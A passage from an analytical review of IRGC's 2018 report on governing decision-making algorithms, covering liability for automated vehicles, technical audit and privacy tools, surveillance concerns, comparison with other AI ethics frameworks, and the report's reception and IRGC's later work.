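At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over the driving. If something fails, the car must reach a safe state by itself, for example by stopping at the roadside. Its makers may limit it to certain conditions, such as one city in good weather. IRGC writes that a Level 4 car does not need a human driver in most situations, which fits badly with the heading above that statement.

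The mix-up probably arises because the loop distinction describes whether a human can intervene, while SAE's levels describe who is responsible for intervening. A Level 5 car, for example, may still have a steering wheel, even though no human is expected to use it. This matters for liability because, under IRGC's grouping, a passenger in a driverless taxi might seem at fault for not taking over.

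### Many hands

The NTSB found failings by several parties to the Tempe crash, but only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Lawyers and ethicists call the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many parties the problem of "many hands". IRGC's report lists users, programmers, operators and data brokers among the possible parties, and adds that more convoluted software makes it harder to trace a fault to one of them.

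IRGC's example is a Toyota Camry that accelerated unintentionally in September 2007. The driver, Jean Bookout, was injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. IRGC wrongly states in the main text that the driver died. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable. A software expert who had examined the source code at length testified that it was badly tangled and that a fault in it could have opened the throttle. NASA engineers had earlier found no electronic cause for such accidents.

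Toyota's engineers wrote the software in this case without machine learning, although IRGC presents the case as a warning about learning algorithms that interact with each other. Experts could read the software's rules and still disagreed about whether those rules were to blame. With a learned system, they could probably tell even less from the code alone.

One solution is to compensate the victim before settling who was at fault. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of July 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. IRGC describes this as claiming "contributory negligence" from other parties, but that term refers to an injured person's own share of the blame, which reduces their compensation. The insurer may limit or refuse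 payment to insured people who altered the software without permission or failed to install a safety-critical update.

The victim no longer has to work out what the software did, but the insurer must do so if it wants to recover its payout, so evidence is still needed.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have a company that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding while the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request. The Act also requires these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", the kind of benchmark IRGC wanted for each field. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

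IRGC noted that a developer's liability might depend on whether the law treats software as a product or a service. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

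The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination as such. It would help the family of a pedestrian killed by a defective car, but not an applicant like OQ whose only harm was a refused loan. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove in a wider range of cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

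## What the report recommends and where it stands among similar work

Most of what IRGC recommends aims to prevent harm, by building rules into algorithms and checking that the algorithms follow them, whereas liability law deals with harm after it has happened. IRGC is firm about these general aims but leaves most of the details open.

| What IRGC recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Standards and good practices that developers build in "by design" | Which standards, and whether anyone must follow them |
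| Quality control, to check that an algorithm keeps to the rules | Who checks, and how often |
| An agreed way to determine a learning algorithm's accuracy | Which way, and whether regulators should prescribe it |
| Clear responsibilities and liabilities | How to divide them among developers, suppliers and users |
| Continuing talks among experts in the field of use, experts on risks across fields, and policymakers | Who organises the talks, and what they should decide |
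| Adaptive governance | What evidence would lead to a change in the rules |

IRGC also lists questions that it leaves open: whether to create new oversight bodies or rely on existing ones, whether to regulate code or the people who operate it, and whether to emphasise users' rights or digital literacy. A government would have to answer the first two before drafting a law.

IRGC's later summaries sound firmer than the report. The report refers to a "need to differentiate" across fields of use, while IRGC's web page about it states that risk evaluation "must be done for each domain", but adds no method for doing so. In slides from November 2018, IRGC also goes further on individual rights, saying that people who believe a decision is wrong should have a right to an explanation and to recourse. Recourse matters because an explanation alone doesn't reverse a decision such as a refused loan. The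 report recommends only more clarity about when a right to explanation exists.

None of the three groups in the proposed talks consists of borrowers, patients or defendants, although IRGC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) calls stakeholder involvement a key component of its Risk Governance Framework. IRGC proposes "at least" three groups, so an organiser could add those people.

### Adaptive governance and moratoriums

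IRGC argues that the technology is changing too quickly for a one-time decision such as a moratorium. It prefers adaptive governance, meaning rules designed to be revised as evidence accumulates. The report describes no procedure for this, but IRGC had one from its work on synthetic biology. As Morgan and colleagues explain, that work called for establishing baselines, gathering new information and setting procedures for changing the initial policies. They also point out that such rules cost money to monitor and can make policy unstable.

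A court that introduced a bail algorithm this way would first record how many defendants it jails and how many of those it releases commit new crimes. It would then publish both figures regularly and state in advance which results would make it withdraw the algorithm. Without such a threshold, a court could call its approach "adaptive" while leaving the algorithm in place and only promising to review it later.

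IRGC recommends special care where damage may be irreversible, so that humans can still stop the process. A court cannot give back months spent in jail the way an insurer can refund an excessive premium. Regular reviews could also miss the most important errors, because a court never learns which jailed defendants would have been harmless.

A moratorium with an end date and conditions for lifting it can be part of adaptive governance, so the contrast between the two is overstated. In June 2020, Amazon stopped police use of its face-recognition software for one year, and later extended the pause. The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches by banning some uses outright and letting the European Commission revise the list of high-risk ones.

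### What the technical tools can prove

IRGC calls technical tools fundamental to governance but does not expect them to solve any of the main problems alone. It lists about a dozen in less than a page, with little explanation of what each can do.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement for every possible input. The invented bank in the previous section could easily prove that more debt never raises an applicant's score, even for applicants nobody has tested, because its formula only subtracts points for debt. However, someone must first write the requirement in mathematical terms, and there is no mathematical definition of which camera images show a pedestrian. Developers can instead put a simple, fixed program around the learned one and verify the fixed program. It could, for example, cap a car's speed whatever the learned part recommends.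 IRGC calls such limits "guard-rails". Their advantage is that they stay the same while the system inside them keeps learning.

A cryptographic commitment is like a sealed envelope. In January the bank combines its rule with a secret random number, puts both through a function that turns any text into a short code, and publishes the code. In March a regulator asks for the rule and the number and repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published code, the regulator has the rule the bank fixed in January, because finding a second rule with the same code is practically impossible.

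IRGC describes commitments as disclosing what an algorithm is supposed to do without revealing its contents. A commitment alone does not do this, since the published commitment reveals nothing about the rule. Joshua Kroll and his colleagues, whose 2016 paper IRGC cites, combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs. The combination would let the bank prove that the committed rule produced a particular decision while keeping the rule secret. It would not show that the rule is fair or that the applicant's data is correct.

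Independent audits test how a system behaves. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%, but a system that makes a million decisions a year could still make almost 3,000 errors. The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise an error and that the system behaves normally during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated the second assumption because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

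Privacy-preserving analysis lets people study sensitive data without learning much about any individual. One method, differential privacy, adds random noise to the results. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S, it guarantees that

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(result from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. A standard way to achieve this changes each published count by 10 on average. That makes a count of 12 useless, though not a count of 10,000, so the protection makes it harder to check whether an algorithm treats a small minority fairly. It also doesn't prevent conclusions about groups. If the results show that people in one district often default, a bank can hold this against a resident whose data were never included.

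IRGC considers open-source software important for trust but "no panacea", partly because people can exploit what they read in the code. Code also explains little about a learned system. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019), a study for members of the European Parliament, similarly concludes that releasing the source code would often not provide meaningful transparency.

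Few people knew how to build these tools in 2018. IRGC feared that only well-resourced organisations would have them for the time being, and might then shape decisions everywhere without proper governance.

### Misuse, surveillance and trust

An algorithm can pass all of these tests and still serve a harmful purpose. IRGC asks who benefits from an algorithm, who bears the risks and who has an incentive to abuse it. It does not expect global agreement on the rules, or that rules will prevent every abuse. It does not propose banning any particular use.

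The report's main example of state surveillance is China's "social ranking", in which the government would score citizens in ways that control their behaviour. The source is a 2017 *Wired* article mostly about Zhima Credit, a private score run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. The Chinese government's own system has consisted mainly of blacklists and compliance records, and has not given each citizen a single national score. The example is therefore weaker than it looks, but the worry is reasonable, and the EU's AI Act has banned harmful forms of social scoring since February 2025.

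IRGC also warns of misuse when an operator discovers that a system works for a second purpose and extends its use without telling the people whose data it processes, which could breach the GDPR. For instance, a shop that predicts purchases might find that it can use the same data to predict pregnancy.

IRGC usefully distinguishes trust, which nobody can mandate, from trustworthy behaviour, which people can expect from institutions. A regulator can make a hospital publish its error rates, admit auditors and compensate patients, but it can't make patients believe in the result, and it shouldn't want them to if the error rates are bad. IRGC's lift analogy illustrates the difference, since the stop button made the lift safer while the calming voice only made people feel safer.

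IRGC adds that apparent distrust of a technology may be a complaint about fairness or access. If so, the remedy is to treat people better, and explaining the technology again will not help. Trust must also extend to the whole chain of people and systems behind a decision, including those who collected the data and those who interpret the output.

### Comparison with other frameworks

IRGC was one of many organisations working on such questions. It cites three other efforts as signs of a shared concern:

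- *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE, appeared in draft in 2016 and 2017 and in a first full edition in 2019.
- The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a 2017 conference in California organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology.
- The OECD was still preparing its AI Principles, which governments adopted in May 2019.

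The European Parliament study followed in April 2019, as did the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed.

| | Main audience | Method | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | AI researchers and those who fund or govern their work | Kept principles that at least 90% of responding attendees supported | Voluntary |
| IEEE | Engineers, companies, policymakers | Committees with several hundred members, public comments | Voluntary, but led to technical standards |
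| IRGC | Policymakers, businesses, researchers | Two-day workshop and literature, no vote | None |
| EU expert group | Everyone who develops, uses or is affected by AI | 52 experts, public consultation | Voluntary |
| European Parliamentary Research Service | Members and staff of the Parliament | Review of literature and existing proposals | None, and not the Parliament's official position |
| OECD | Governments and organisations that develop or use AI | Expert group, then adoption by governments | Political commitment, not legally binding |

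The documents differ in the guidance they offer for algorithms used in court. Under the Asilomar principles, a system involved in judicial decisions should provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The OECD wants people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge the outcome, using information they can easily understand. The IRGC report only raises the question of due process, so it would give a judge less direction than the other two. However, it better explains why the matter is difficult, for example because an organisation can invent a plausible explanation.

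The European Parliamentary Research Service covers much the same ground as IRGC but comes closer to a legislative programme. It proposes four policy options:

- raising awareness, including through watchdogs and whistleblowers;
- accountability for algorithms in the public sector;
- regulatory oversight and legal liability in the private sector;
- global coordination.

The report finds that market solutions are mostly ineffective and that much self-regulation is a reaction to bad publicity. It also considers a regulator whose powers could range from nudges to approval tests before a product goes on sale.

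That study also points to a practical weakness in IRGC's reliance on standards, since a company that wanted to follow its advice in 2018 had few finished standards to build in. The study estimated that the first international standards on algorithmic transparency and accountability were 1.5 to four years away. The IEEE published a standard on ethical concerns in system design in September 2021, but did not publish its standard on algorithmic bias until January 2025.

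The expert group's guidelines had a clearer route into law. Larsson (2021) describes them in *AI in the EU* as a sign of a continuing governance challenge and recounts what followed. Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation in her first 100 days as Commission president, and in February 2020 the Commission published a white paper with regulatory options. The AI Act's preamble refers to the guidelines.

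The OECD revised its principles in 2023 and 2024, partly to account for general-purpose and generative AI. IRGC did not revise its report, which mentions neither general-purpose models nor AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision). These omissions are understandable in a 2018 text, but they limit its advice. IRGC wants each field to judge algorithms by its own benchmarks. The same model may now draft a diagnosis, a loan refusal and a court filing, and although each field can still test its own use, none controls the underlying model. An agent may also take hundreds of steps before a human sees the result, which makes supervision "on the loop" even harder.

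### What the participants' other work shows

Several workshop participants also contributed to other governance work, but the dates mostly suggest that IRGC did not influence it. IRGC reproduced a second list of risks from a 2015 paper by Michael Latzer and two colleagues. They arranged the options for governing algorithms from market solutions through self-regulation to state intervention, and concluded that no single solution fits every case. IRGC also cites them for its own list of governance options. The European Parliamentary Research Service uses almost the same categories, probably taken from the same paper rather than from IRGC.

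Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University, who attended the Rüschlikon workshop, chaired the IEEE initiative and belonged to the EU expert group. The IEEE had already published two drafts by then, and the Commission had named its experts the month before the workshop. Karine Perset, who also attended, worked on the OECD's principles. Both could have used ideas from the workshop in their other work, but their attendance doesn't show that they did.

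Similar wording is weak evidence of influence too. Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich, another participant, surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines with Anna Jobin and Marcello Ienca in 2019. They found transparency in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68 and responsibility in 60. Because these recommendations are so common, a later document that shares them could have got them from many sources.

### Reception and follow-up work

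The most direct sign of policy interest is a comment in IRGC's annual report for 2018, in which an unnamed person in the public sector called the publication "quite relevant" for current and upcoming work on AI within the European Commission. A consultant praised the "high-quality and sobriety of the work", but the page layout makes it unclear whether this refers to the algorithms report or to a workshop on precision medicine. IRGC chose which comments to print, and neither of these shows that anyone used the report.

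Swiss Re's *Case study on algorithmic decision-making* also mentions the workshop, but Swiss Re helped pay for it and had already written about AI liability in 2017.

The report seems to have received few academic citations at first. IRGC's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) counts 214 citations of IRGC publications that year and names five titles, none of them the report on algorithms. The least cited of the five accounts for 4%, or about nine citations, so if these were the top five, the algorithms report had no more than about nine. IRGC quotes one citation of the algorithms report, from an article on data science in water engineering that cites it on accountability. The article's author appears to be Janet Hering, a member of the IRGC foundation's advisory committee.

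The report had a more visible effect on IRGC's own later work. In September 2019 IRGC held a workshop, again with the Swiss Re Institute, on deepfakes (synthetic images, video, audio and text made with machine learning). The resulting brief, *Forged Authenticity*, sorts the harm into damage to reputation, financial loss and manipulation of decisions, and considers each for individuals, organisations and society. It identifies 15 possible responses, including better detection and bans where someone can demonstrate harm. The brief is more specific than the 2018 report, which has a single entry on manipulation and malicious use in its list of risks.

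IRGC also took part in Trigger, an EU research project that ran from 2019 to 2022. According to IRGC, its work there drew on the earlier work on algorithms but stressed the need to go beyond general principles. In *Review of current governance regimes and EU initiatives concerning AI*, Collins, Florin and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI governance around the world and then, according to IRGC, examined driverless cars, public administration and healthcare. The 2018 report had mostly supplied questions for this kind of field-by-field work.

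Nearly 150 people attended an IRGC conference on governance "of and by" digital technology in November 2020. IRGC's *Governance Of and By Digital Technology* (2020), the briefing for the event, warns that algorithms could take decisions away from societies or make their decision-making worse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called for basic rights to mental security in a keynote, according to *Stuart Russell Speaks at Governance Of and By Digital Technology Conference* (2020), a notice from CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley.

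By then IRGC's position was shifting. EPFL's *Nine recommendations for the governance of AI systems in Europe* lists the recommendations that concluded the Trigger work. Florin (2022) presented them to a wider audience in *Nine recommendations for the governance of AI systems*. They include field-specific regulation, which the 2018 report also recommended, but add "ethical red lines" and a precautionary approach to some applications. These additions go clearly beyond the 2018 report, which had warned against one-time decisions. The Commission had already proposed the AI Act, with its list of banned practices, when Florin's article appeared, so the article cannot have prompted the bans.

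IRGC closed in 2023. Morgan and colleagues write that it had struggled to find additional funding because it was an academic institution that acted as a think tank and served an international audience. Attempts to merge with other Swiss bodies failed. Its assets went to an energy research laboratory at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute, which keeps IRGC's publications accessible.

In their retrospective, Morgan and colleagues include decision-making algorithms among the topics on which IRGC made "important contributions", but not among the six, such as driverless cars, for which they give case histories. They concede that it is difficult to measure IRGC's impact beyond anecdotes, and quote a former OECD director who called IRGC "the scout before the caravan". The available evidence suggests, more modestly, that IRGC set out the problems with algorithms early and clearly, then used the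 report as a starting point for its own work.
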